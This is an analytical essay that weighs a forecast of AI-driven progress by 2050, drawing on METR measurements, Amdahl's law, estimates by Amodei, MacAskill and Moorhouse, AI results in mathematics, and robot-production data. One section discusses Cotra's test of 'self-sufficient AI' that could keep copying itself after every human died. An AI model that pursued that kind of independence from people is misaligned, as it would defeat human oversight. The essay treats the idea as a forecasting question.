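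The 46% completion rate doesn't measure how much faster researchers work. If their whole job consisted of such tasks, and the ones AI completed took them no time to assign or check, they would work at most 1.85 times as fast. Real jobs also include deciding what to try, and staff probably choose the tasks that suit the agents. In September, OpenAI announced in an earlier post with the same title, *Research acceleration* (2026), that it had an "automated research intern" able to carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But it also warned that overall progress probably wouldn't keep pace with the growth in code and experiments, because research has many other potential bottlenecks.

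Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal capability index had risen steadily, and the company attributed an unusually good score for its Gemini 4 Argon model to more compute and organisational investment.

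A month later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the Financial Times that recursive self-improvement was a significant factor in the company's recent gains. *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement* (Faridi, 2026) explains the term as techniques that let AI systems help improve later versions of themselves. AI could do this without making progress faster than the old trend. The October report deserves more weight because it is based on a measurement over time.

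It is good evidence against a general rule that a company's progress doubles once AI writes most of its code. Anthropic may use AI better than its rivals do, or it may have had more to gain in late 2025 from methods they already used.

### Longer tasks

METR also tests public models on a common set of tasks. It times skilled people on each task where it can, then estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model has a 50% chance of completing. A horizon of eight hours means the model completes about half of the tasks that would take a person eight hours, however long the model itself takes.

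METR's original data showed horizons doubling about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that by November 2026 they were doubling about every 3.6 months, and the best public models had horizons of up to 27 hours. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people it tested.

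Measurements of long tasks are less reliable. In January, METR (2026) said it had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks in its set that lasted eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest. The set is also weighted towards work that a computer can check. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing a research direction is more like those tasks than like fixing a bug, so AI could take over most of the programming in AI research well before it takes over the work that needs judgement.

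### A sudden fall in prediction error

Some of the most striking evidence comes from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Researchers measure its errors as loss, or log-perplexity, which falls as the model gives higher probability to the text that comes next. In November 2026, OpenAI published the loss of 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5, on a fixed sample of its own code.

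Cotra and Denain's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), written with Tom Cunningham for METR, found that the decline in loss sped up sharply in February 2026, from 0.022 a year to 0.156, about seven times as fast. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to compute, would have suggested a slowdown.

A sevenfold acceleration in loss does not mean AI made research seven times as fast. On LessWrong, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offered a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years. When it solved the problem around March 2026, it could apply two years of accumulated human research at once, and then use computing power it had been unable to use before. gw was not certain of this but considered it the leading explanation. It fits the timing well, and if it is right, the fall in loss should slow once OpenAI has caught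 up.

Broader measures of capability did not show the same break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a hypothesis that METR offered for this in a note of 5 December. Models may differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, so a model that predicts text better need not improve equally on tasks.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, also published his company's loss curve. After pretraining, models learn to solve science problems and write code through reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that loss doesn't depend on this later training. Loss can therefore leave out much of what makes a model useful for research.

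### From one company's models to all technology

METR's finding is about AI models that score better on well-specified tasks. AI research is unusually easy for AI to speed up, because much of it is programming and many experiments run entirely on computers. A doubled pace in AI research doesn't imply a doubled pace in batteries or medicine, where researchers also have to build things and wait for results.

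Cotra's square rule gives a rough estimate of the labour uplift her forecast would require. Suppose the rule held for all technology, with laboratories and machines in place of experiment compute, and that nobody added equipment faster than before. The constant-pace reading of "10,000 years" requires progress at 400 times the usual pace, which would then take a labour uplift of 160,000. The historical reading requires only 12 to 23 years of progress per calendar year, or an uplift of roughly 140 to 530. If ideas became harder to find, the required uplifts would all be higher.

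Once AI does all of the research, the number of researchers depends on the number of chips, so an uplift in the hundreds seems much less strange than it would with human researchers. An uplift of 160,000 is harder to believe. But if the world first built up to 100 times as much equipment, the square rule would require an uplift of only 1,600 for the same 400-fold pace.

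## How much faster would science and technology advance if AI did all the thinking?

Even AI that did all the thinking would speed up only part of a research project. Imagine a team that takes 1,000 days to develop a longer-lasting battery. The researchers spend 300 days thinking, which includes reading, planning, analysing results and writing them up. They spend another 300 mixing materials and testing cells, 200 building equipment, and 200 waiting for parts to arrive, cells to wear out and officials to give permission.

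If AI did the thinking instantly, the project would still take 700 days, so it would be only 1.43 times as fast. Computer scientists call the general formula Amdahl's law:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − p + p/s)

Here p is the share of the project's time that a step took before it was sped up, and s is how many times faster that step becomes. If thinking took 30% of the time (p = 0.3), thinking ten times as fast makes the project 1.37 times as fast, and thinking infinitely fast makes it 1.43 times as fast. Beyond the first tenfold gain, faster thinking hardly helps unless it also shortens the other work.

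The constant-pace reading of Cotra's "10,000 years" requires progress at 400 times the usual pace. At that speed, the whole battery project would take two and a half days. Even if the thinking were instant, the team would have to do everything else 280 times as fast. The historical reading requires only 12 to 23 times the usual pace, so the project would have to take 43 to 83 days, and the team would have to do the other work 8 to 16 times as fast. If the 200 days of waiting could not be shortened, the project could go at most five times as fast.

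The limit applies to a single project, but a field can also advance by running more projects at once. Ten teams working on ten separate battery problems could produce ten times as many results, even if each team still needed 700 days. The limit matters most when each project needs the previous one's result.

### How better thinking could shorten the other work

People who expect a large speed-up reply that the other 700 days are not fixed. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic and has worked in biology, imagined AI as a "virtual biologist" that designs experiments, directs laboratory robots and human assistants, and invents new ways to measure things.

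Better thinking can reduce the number of experiments a team needs. Amodei's example is CRISPR, a gene-editing tool that biologists adapted from a bacterial immune system. They had known about that system since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could edit genes with it. He estimates that about one major discovery of this kind a year drives more than half of progress in biology. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests to him that skill matters more than lengthy searching. He thinks AI could make them at least ten times as often.

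More thinking can replace new data only where existing evidence contains the clues needed. Particle physicists, for example, have many theories and too little data to choose between them. Amodei doubts that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.

A laboratory could also run many experiments at once. On a 2025 Epoch AI podcast, the organization's director, Jaime Sevilla, and his colleague Yafah Edelman suggested that a million simultaneous experiments might be worth six or seven rounds of ordinary ones. Each round of a careful search might narrow the options to one in eight, so six or seven rounds are enough to pick one option from about a million. Testing all million together does the same job in a single round. This suits chemistry, battery materials and cell biology, where samples are small and cheap, but not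 fusion reactors. Even in chemistry, running a million times as many experiments makes progress less than ten times faster when each round depends on the last.

Simulation can replace some experiments. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, lists biochemistry, materials science, robotics and the movement of drugs through the body among the fields where this might work. Simulation requires good data or well-understood rules. In chaotic systems, tiny errors in the starting measurements soon ruin a prediction, and Amodei expects even very powerful AI to predict such systems only slightly further ahead.

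Smaller apparatus can be faster too. The time heat or a chemical takes to spread through a sample grows with the square of the sample's width, so a sample one-tenth as wide can take one-hundredth of the time. But cells divide no faster in a tiny dish, and a turbine design that works in a small model may crack at full size.

Automated laboratories could save time by never closing. One that runs all 168 hours of the week instead of 40 gets 4.2 times as much done with the same instruments. The gain is largest in routine work, such as mixing and measuring liquids, and smallest where every experiment needs a new machine. Until robots can do the work, AI could direct human technicians, and Sevilla and Edelman discussed the possibility that AI guidance would let people with little training take such jobs.

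### Clinical trials, ageing and large machines

AI might speed up even medicine, often cited as a field it can't hurry, if it helps design more effective drugs. Amodei thinks much of the delay in clinical trials comes from testing drugs that barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months and has serious side effects, so doctors need a huge study to tell whether it is worth taking. A drug with a large, obvious effect needs fewer patients and gets approved sooner. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID in nine months, and Amodei thinks two months would have been enough.

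He therefore expects a drug to take about a year from start to finish, with many drugs in development at once and a few attempts at each. That would be much faster than usual, but still 146 times as long as the two and a half days the battery team would have with a 400-fold speed-up.

Ageing is harder because its effects take decades to appear. Amodei expects AI to help double the human lifespan to about 150 years, but someone who is 60 in 2032 will be only 78 in 2050, so nobody could confirm by then that a treatment keeps people alive to 150. Researchers would instead need biomarkers, measurements in the body that reliably show how fast a person is ageing. Finding them is partly an intellectual problem, but proving that a biomarker predicts death at 110 requires waiting or trusting evidence from shorter-lived animals.

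Building large machines involves several delays. A new particle accelerator needs a site, tunnels, magnets and years of construction before it produces any data. AI could improve the design and schedule, but concrete would still take time to set, and the speed of automated construction would depend on the available robots and factories.

In a general answer to such objections, Cotra told 80,000 Hours that when people who expect fast change examine a specific bottleneck, they find that it might lower the maximum growth rate but gives no reason for growth to stop at 2%, or even at 10%. The battery example supports this, since a fixed 200-day wait still permits progress at five times the usual pace, but her comparison with hunter-gatherers requires a pace 12 to 23 times the usual one.

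### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI will probably produce a century of technological progress in ten years or less, starting soon after AI systems can together do as much research as all human researchers. They calculated how much research effort this would take, using a version of the idea production function:

growth rate of technology = α · S^0.75 · A^−2.4

S is research effort, α is a constant and A is again the level of technology. The exponent of −2.4 means that ideas quickly become harder to find. Each time technology doubles, the same effort produces only about a fifth as much percentage growth.

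To make technology advance ten times as fast for a decade, effort must first rise by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5. It must then grow by 40% a year instead of the usual 4%, because easy ideas run out faster, and that multiplies it by another 29 over the decade. Together, the two increases multiply effort by about 620.

In MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative case, AI research effort grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in ten years. Their formula converts that growth into more than 300 years of progress. To allow for experiments and equipment, they raise the increase in effort needed for a century of progress in a decade to 10,000-fold, which is still far below ten-million-fold.

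The answer depends on whether extra thinking keeps helping. MacAskill and Moorhouse also tried a more pessimistic formula, following a point made by Trammell, in which researchers soon run out of work they can do in parallel. Each tenfold increase in effort then adds the same amount to the pace of progress. Ten million times the effort makes progress only about 13 times as fast, even before accounting for ideas getting harder to find. They concede that under this formula, AI would no longer clearly bring a century of progress in a decade.

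Their other defence is that overall progress depends on the average across fields, so a century's worth could happen with no advance in medicine or particle physics. This is less useful for Cotra's forecast, because a century of progress mostly in mathematics, computer science and theoretical economics would leave farms, houses and human bodies much as they are.

### The compressed 21st century

Amodei expects powerful AI to deliver the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within five to ten years, which he calls the "compressed 21st century". He defines powerful AI as millions of copies of a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person.

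He lists five things that limit what such intelligence can do. Processes in the outside world, such as cell growth, happen at their own speed. Data may be missing. Some systems are too complex to predict. People impose limits through laws, habits and the need to avoid harm. And physical laws can't be broken. He expects AI to find ways around many of these limits over time, for instance by inventing cell tests that replace animal tests.

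Amodei is open to 1,000 years of biological progress in five to ten years, but very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one year. The two views are consistent if many projects run in parallel, because thousands of five-year projects would deliver very little in the first year and a great deal in the sixth.

Sevilla and Edelman expected a smaller speedup. They settled on an estimate that science would move roughly three times as fast once AI can do all intellectual work but before robots are common, though they thought some fields might make a decade of progress in a year. They were also unsure how much AI far smarter than any human would add.

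| Estimate | Years of progress | Calendar years | Pace relative to today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sevilla and Edelman, before robots | 30 | 10 | 3 |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse | 100 or more | 10 | 10 or more |
| Amodei, biology | 50 to 100 | 5 to 10 | 5 to 20 |
| Amodei, biology, a possibility he is open to | 1,000 | 5 to 10 | 100 to 200 |
| Cotra, historical reading | 290 to 580 | 25 | 12 to 23 |
| Cotra, constant-pace reading | 10,000 | 25 | 400 |

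On the constant-pace reading, science and technology would have to advance 20 times as fast as the top of Amodei's main range, in every field and for 25 years. Under MacAskill and Moorhouse's formula, 10,000 years of progress would require research effort to grow by a factor with more than 170 digits, which no supply of chips could provide.

The historical reading is much closer to the published estimates. At ten times today's pace, the 18 years from 2032 to 2050 would bring 180 years of progress, which is too little. At 20 times, they would bring 360, enough for the lowest historical estimate but not the highest. If AI research effort grew fivefold every year throughout that period, MacAskill and Moorhouse's main formula would give roughly 600 years, but without accounting for laboratories, equipment or waiting. So Cotra's forecast requires progress near the top of Amodei's range for biology,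 not only in biology but also in energy, materials and construction, and for almost twice as long as the period he described.

### What AI did in mathematics

Mathematicians need no laboratory, so their work is nearly all thinking, and AI transformed it in 2026. *当数学堡垒被攻克，其他学科能否迎来AI突破时刻？* (季, 2026), a report from a Chinese science forum in September, describes how OpenAI's agents took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Anthropic's Claude took 11 days to turn the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check line by line. Within weeks, OpenAI released more than 300 further results.

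In November AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers. According to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026), the same ten-day period also brought proofs that major classes of algebraic problems differ in difficulty, and solutions to many smaller conjectures. A 16-year-old found some of those solutions by running AI from a laptop.

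Lu Pinyan, a computer scientist at the September forum, was not very surprised. He explained that once mathematicians have written a problem in a formal language, finding a proof becomes a search through moves with fixed rules, which computers do better than people. A computer can also check the finished proof, so nobody has to wait for an experiment.

People still did some of the thinking. In *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?*, the astrophysicist Frank (2026) points out that people chose the problems and gave the machines the history of earlier human attempts. Frank calls the results a real achievement but questions the idea that AI will soon "solve physics". One of November's other results, a candidate theory of quantum gravity that AI helped to produce, shows the difficulty. Unlike a proof, a theory of gravity can be consistent and still not describe the world.

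### Have discoveries sped up overall?

Famous results might be exceptions, so a count of ordinary discoveries is a useful check. In August 2026, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR collected every public data series they could find for *How much has discovery accelerated?* and looked for changes of pace around January 2026.

| Field and measure | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Security flaws reported in cURL (data transfer) | 9 | 36 by 24 June |
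| Security flaws reported in OpenSSL (encryption) | 6 | 39 by 5 August |
| Security flaws reported in Firefox (web browser) | 210 | 342 by 4 August |
| New combinatorics papers a month | 368 on average | 743 in July |

The number of software flaws discovered rose by 45% in the first half of the year. The increase was smaller for severe flaws, and the number of flaws that attackers were known to exploit rose by only 10%. The gap between discovery and exploitation may narrow, because attackers can take months to use a flaw.

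In mathematics, Cunningham and Rush thought an acceleration was likely but hard to measure. AI had helped solve three problems from well-known lists in 2026, but they called this weak evidence because such lists are short. The doubling in combinatorics papers shows more activity, but not necessarily more knowledge. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (Brand, 2026) had found in June that papers did not contain more theorems or figures than before, and that output per author had risen mainly because teams had grown.

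Surprisingly, none of seven data series on optimisation, which includes making algorithms faster, showed a clear acceleration, even though computers can easily check this work. The chess program Stockfish, for instance, was still gaining about 50 rating points a year. Cunningham and Rush suggested that companies may have spent less on AI for these problems or kept their discoveries secret, or that the problems may be harder for AI.

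"Years of progress" can mean very different things depending on which years set the standard, because progress was uneven even when people did all the work. One of the seven series tracks the exponent of matrix multiplication, which describes how quickly the number of calculations grows as the tables of numbers get larger. Mathematicians lowered the best known value from about 2.807 in 1969 to 2.376 in 1990, but by only 0.0024 between 2010 and 2024. At the later pace, the earlier drop would have taken about 2,500 years instead of 21.

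None of these series covers physical technology. Cunningham and Rush included only one that does, a database of costs for 66 technologies, and it stops in 2013. They therefore had no recent measurements for most of the fields Cotra bases her yardstick on, such as batteries, industrial chemistry and spacecraft.

### Proteins, materials and medicine

Proteins designed by AI still have to work in a test tube. In November OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general-purpose models could design new proteins by reasoning and writing code. The goal was small proteins that attach to a chosen target, as many drugs do.

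凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that 35 of 322 protein designs (10.9%) attached to their targets in laboratory tests, with at least one success for each of the five targets. GPT-6.2 designed the proteins' shapes, and specialised models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and helped choose which designs to test. The specialised model RFdiffusion achieved 19% in its original paper, but the two rates are hard to compare because the targets and tests were different.

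The models did better when they changed proteins that already worked. They redesigned the binding parts of six nanobodies (small antibodies), and 128 of 182 new versions (70%) attached to their targets. With fragments of five antibodies used as medicines, 179 of 272 versions (66%) still attached to their targets.

These are impressive results for a model not built specifically for biology. But a laboratory had to make and test all 322 original designs to find the 35 that worked. Attaching to a target is also only an early step towards a medicine. Researchers would still have to find out whether the protein is safe, reaches the right tissue and helps patients.

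A study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT suggests that such testing is already holding researchers back. Gamble (2026) reports in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* that the 637 American and British researchers surveyed said AI saved them about seven hours a week, and nearly half said they had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. If researchers could use all of the saved time equally well, they could do about 1.2 times as much work in a 40-hour week. Hall adds in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that researchers use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory.

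Biologists at the September forum worried about data as well. AlphaFold, the AI that predicts protein shapes, succeeded partly because scientists had already recorded the positions of atoms in a great many proteins. Ying Kejun of Stanford said that most of biology has no such complete record. He compared a common measurement of gene activity in single cells to knowing how often each letter appears in a book without having the text. Qian Cheng of Suzhou Laboratory said that in materials science, getting from a design on paper to industrial production often takes decades. Graphene, for example, is more than 20 years old and still has few mature uses.

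### Is mathematics a preview of other sciences?

The optimistic case, which Smith (2026) makes in *A golden age of science is coming*, is that AI can do things human researchers can't do even in groups. The results in mathematics support him, since AI solved problems within months that generations of experts had failed to solve. If biology and materials science contain many overlooked ideas like CRISPR, AI should find them too, and it could also invent cheaper and faster experiments.

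Mathematics therefore probably shows what will happen to the thinking in other sciences, especially where computers can check the answers, but not how fast those sciences will advance overall. AI's success in mathematics makes it more believable that AI will take over the battery team's 300 days of thought, but gives little evidence about the other 700 days. The growing backlog of untested ideas suggests that by late 2026 thinking had sped up more than testing.

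Zhao Yajie, a biologist at the forum, proposed a tenfold fall in the cancer death rate as a better test for the life sciences. According to Amodei, the rate has been falling by about 2% a year. At that pace, a tenfold fall would take 114 years. If it happened between 2032 and 2050, medicine would have progressed a little over six times as fast as usual on one of its hardest problems. That would be within Amodei's range but only about half the lowest average pace that Cotra's comparison with hunter-gatherers requires.

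## Could AI and robots build more AI and robots without people?

The world Cotra expects in 2050 would require physical production as well as better software, because a fixed stock of chips can run only so many AI systems and someone still has to build everything else. On Epoch AI's podcast, Sevilla estimated that Americans spend about 30% of their working time on tasks they could do entirely remotely. He thought automating those tasks over a decade might raise growth to 10% a year, but 30% growth would take robots. The historical reading of "10,000 years" requires output to grow by about 50% a year or more, so machines would also have to do the physical work, including making more machines.

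### What self-sufficient AI would have to do

In January 2026 Cotra proposed a test for this step. AI systems would be self-sufficient if, after every human suddenly died, they could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely, using the factories, power plants and robots already in place.

An AI might know how to run a power station and still fail the test because people had kept that job for themselves and nobody had built the robots for it. But Cotra thinks AI companies, chip factories and their suppliers will race to automate their own work, and she doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay them by more than a couple of years.

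To keep running without people, AI would need robots to repair and eventually replace the power grid, the chips and the buildings that house them. To grow, the AI and robots would have to build more data centres and power plants. They would also have to run the whole chain from quartz mines to finished chips, including the lithography machines that print circuits onto silicon with light. Every machine in this chain has parts that wear out, so other machines would have to make replacements. Over longer periods, the AI would have to cope with exhausted mines, heat and pollution from its own industry, and geomagnetic storms, which can damage power grids.

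Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years of her post, and more likely than not will exist within ten. If a plague killed everyone in early 2036, she thinks the machines would probably carry on for centuries. She also expects a confusing period before then, when people still do a few jobs and nobody is sure whether the machines could manage without them.

### Better chips and more chips

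Two of Davidson's three feedback loops depend on chip factories. In the chip-technology loop, AI designs better chips. Davidson roughly estimates the returns to research in this loop at 7, which implies that each doubling of chip performance would take 55% as long as the last if research were the only constraint. But a wafer takes months to pass through a factory, and engineers need years to equip a factory for a new process. These delays limit how fast the loop can repeat until machines speed up manufacturing too.

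The chip-production loop can work without new ideas, because AI and robots could build a second factory like the first. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill argue that the case for self-reinforcing growth is stronger in physical industry than in software. Finding a better algorithm tends to get harder each time, but copying a factory doesn't, at least while there is enough land, ore and energy.

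Copying alone produces growth at a steady rate. Growth speeds up only if the technology improves too. If the number of chips and the power of each chip both doubled every year, total compute would double every six months.

### Human hands, then robots, then very small machines

In *The industrial explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) expect physical industry to speed up in three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers. Someone with no training might wear a camera and an earpiece while an AI with an expert's knowledge tells them what to do. Davidson and Hadshar think this could raise physical output tenfold within a few years.

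Sevilla expected a much smaller effect. He guessed that moving AI-guided workers into robot-making might raise production by about 50%, because people can't easily move to where the work is and would have only the existing machines to use. David Manheim made the opposite criticism, according to a commenter on *The industrial explosion*. He argued that if the best workers are many times better than average, AI that brought everyone up to their level could add more than Davidson and Hadshar had assumed.

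In the second stage, robots take over the physical work from people. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that a fully automated system of robots and factories could copy itself about once a year with current physical technology, if AI did all the thinking.

The third stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build things with atomic precision. Davidson and MacAskill discuss an argument that it could let physical industry double every week. A 65,000-fold expansion would take 16 years at one doubling a year, but less than four months at one a week. Nobody has built such machines, so the weekly figure is far more speculative than the yearly one.

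### Why a robot economy might double every year

The most detailed support for yearly doubling comes from *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) by Damon Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving, where Cotra used to work. Binder first explains why economies don't already grow this fast. A country that doubled its factories would have nobody to staff the new ones, so people consume about four-fifths of what they produce and spend most of the rest on replacing worn-out equipment. If factories could also produce their own workers, it would make sense to reinvest far more.

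To estimate the resulting growth, Binder used the US government's 2017 input–output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. He combined them with a method from the mathematician John von Neumann for finding the fastest rate at which a set of industries can grow together. In the simplest case, $100 worth of machines, buildings and robots makes another $100 worth in a year, after repairs, so the total doubles. The full calculation also has to keep the industries in balance, because extra steel is no use without the electricity to work it.

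Binder found that a fully automated economy could double its physical output roughly every year, or in well under two years once he allowed for construction delays. If it reinvested only half its output and people consumed the rest, it would double every 20 months. Robots and chips make up such a small part of the total that even a tenfold rise in their cost would hardly change the result.

Growth would be slower at first, because the world has few robots and few of the machine tools that make them. In Binder's model of the transition, electricity generation doubles in about four years, then doubles again in another two.

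Binder's calculation of how fast machines could multiply assumes that they could do all the work. The tables also average over thousands of specialised products, so they can hide a shortage of one essential part. But Binder assumes that nobody invents anything new and that robots use methods designed for human workers, and both assumptions probably make his estimate too low.

### From 20,000 robots to a billion

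Robot production is still small, apart from vacuum cleaners and drones. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates how many robots of each kind manufacturers made in 2025.

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Recent doubling time of production |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
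| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

The growth in humanoid robots is less impressive than it looks because it started from almost nothing. The robots can't yet do much useful work, so most buyers wanted them for research or marketing.

The world had about 20,000 humanoid robots at the end of 2025, assuming production had been doubling every six months. That number would reach 655 million after 15 doublings and 1.3 billion after 16. The next table shows when it would pass a billion if AI and robots began to multiply without people at the start of 2034, two years after AI starts to beat human experts.

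| Humanoids at the start of 2034 | Doublings to pass a billion | Date if each takes one year | Date if each takes two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 16 | 2050 | 2066 |
| 1 million | 10 | 2044 | 2054 |
| 10 million | 7 | 2041 | 2048 |

The last row is possible only if human-run factories build most of those ten million robots first. Denain and Rivière thought that if robots became useful enough at the end of 2027 to set off a huge surge in demand, manufacturers could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. A new robot factory takes six to nine months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. The world's entire output of them would be enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year.

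If a billion robots worked all 168 hours of the week, and each did as much per hour as a person, they would do the work of about four billion people on a 40-hour week, which is roughly the world's present workforce. Even in the last row, with yearly doublings until 2050, robots would do only about 750 times as many hours of work as people do now. World output would have to rise at least 24,000-fold to match the change since 8000 BC, so each hour of work would also have to produce over 30 times as much. Copying today's machines at that rate would therefore not be enough for Cotra's forecast, at least if progress is measured by output. The machines would have to improve or start doubling faster.

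### Brains or bodies?

Timothy B. Lee thinks nearly all of this is much further away. In his debate with Cotra, he gave self-sufficient AI less than a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years and a 10% to 20% chance of never arriving. His median estimate was 50 years away, well after 2050. He wouldn't be surprised if AI were clever enough within ten years, but he doubts it would have the bodies it needs.

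Cotra and Lee disagree first about why today's humanoids aren't useful. Cotra suspects that software holds them back more than hardware, as she thinks it did with self-driving cars. Lee points to the human hand, which has many joints and touch sensors. Robots can dance, but they struggle to pick something up without crushing it. Clara Collier, who moderated, mentioned roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that engineers lack sensors that could record what a hand feels, so AI has no such data to learn from. The usual reply is that self-driving cars don't see as people do either, but compensate with radar and lasers.

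Binder offers some support for Cotra. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over 50 years, and people have operated machines remotely to handle radioactive material and perform surgery. Amputees have farmed and welded using a split hook with two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. He adds that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot, because both require the same planning, prediction and quick control. Cotra's AI, which outperforms human experts, should by definition be able to operate a robot remotely at least as well as the best human operator.

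In 2026, robots improved quickly but were still unreliable. In July, Google DeepMind's Carolina Parada announced a model for controlling a humanoid's whole body (*Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). The robot picked an object up off the floor in only 45.7% of attempts (Lellouche, 2026, *Google dévoile Gemini Robotics 2, une IA pour robot humanoïde*). With five-fingered hands, it screwed in a light bulb in 36% of attempts and tied a bin bag in 44% (Humanoid.guide, *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*). Two robot arms with simple grippers did better, at 74% for picking things up and placing them and 90% for precise insertion.

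Those figures partly support Lee, since the more human-like hands did worse. But the same hands unscrewed a bulb 92% of the time, so the hardware can at least grip and turn one. Better software then brought large gains within months. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced a new model in November, and a Chinese news report, 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), compares it with an earlier one. Success at closing a toolbox lid rose from 0% to 93%, and at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan from 0% to 52%. If both models controlled the same robots, software had been the main obstacle in those tasks.

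Google DeepMind also tried the new model on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. A humanoid called Apollo 2 picked metal brackets out of bins and placed them in containers in the order the line needed them. It succeeded 96% of the time, but 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) notes that the company didn't disclose how many attempts the robot made, how long the trial lasted or how fast the line ran. A robot with a 96% success rate on each step would complete a job of 20 such steps without a mistake only 44% of the time. The rest of the time, the robot or someone else would have to notice and correct the errors.

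Binder notes that general-purpose language models already run robot arms, fly drones and program robot dogs, and that hobbyists have wired them into homemade robots.

Cotra had said she would expect self-sufficient AI to arrive later if general-purpose robotics made no progress over the next couple of years. The results from 2026 show plenty of progress, but they don't yet show robots that could run a factory.

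### Wear, repair and slow deployment

Lee also objects that robot bodies wear out. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a charge and need repairs after a few days, while a human body can work for decades and heals its own cuts. If every robot had to go back to the factory each week to replace a failed elbow motor, factories would have to service the whole robot population 52 times a year just to keep them working.

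Cotra asked whether people should simply extrapolate robot production once it was clearly doubling every year, as they do with solar panels. Lee agreed that falling costs are fairly predictable once mass production begins, but said reliability is harder to predict. He said that ten years ago the self-driving car company Waymo could handle 99% of situations correctly, but nobody could tell how long it would take to reach 99.99%.

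He also described Starship's delivery robots, boxes on wheels that carry lunch at four miles an hour. When he saw them at George Mason University six years earlier, they worked well and he thought they would soon be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since, but the robots still aren't everywhere. He suspects that repairs, human support and thin profits slowed their spread.

These examples are good evidence that a working robot can take many years to spread, but weaker evidence about chip factories, where Collier thought the financial incentive would be much stronger. Starship also didn't have millions of expert-level AI engineers to make its robots cheaper and easier to repair. Lee's argument still applies to finding out which parts fail after a year of use, because even a very capable engineer has to wait for some of that evidence.

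Cotra's forecast also includes a route without conventional robots. Very capable AI might direct laboratory work to make small, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee accepts that sufficiently clever AI would probably find some solution, but thinks a new kind of technology could take decades to develop.

### What chip workers know

Building more AI and robots would take practical knowledge as well as good robots. Lee imagines everyone in the semiconductor industry disappearing but leaving behind the machines and textbooks. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers in Taiwan know things that nobody has written down, such as which settings stop a particular machine from causing a particular fault.

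Cotra answered that companies could train AI on those jobs before any such disaster, because automating them would be profitable. She said AI might also become so good at learning that it could read the textbooks, do the work badly at first and improve by trial and error.

Lee wasn't sure that automation would be so profitable, because chip factories have probably automated most of their routine tasks already, and replacing the remaining staff might not make the machines run faster. Cotra replied that the profit would come from building more factories, since AI companies already want more chips than the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC can supply. Lee suspects that a shortage of people with the right experience may be what limits new factories. If so, that is also a strong reason to teach AI what those people know.

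### The last 1% of the work

Lee's strongest point may be that AI would still need people for odd jobs, such as climbing telephone poles, pulling cables through crawl spaces and fixing whatever breaks at a mine in Chile. A robot might do 99% of the work at each place, but a person would have to be there for the rest. Cotra suggested that a large AI population might soon need only thousands of people, while Lee thought it would need far more, perhaps tens of millions. Cotra guessed that tens of millions are necessary today, and would like someone to map the whole supply chain and track how the number falls.

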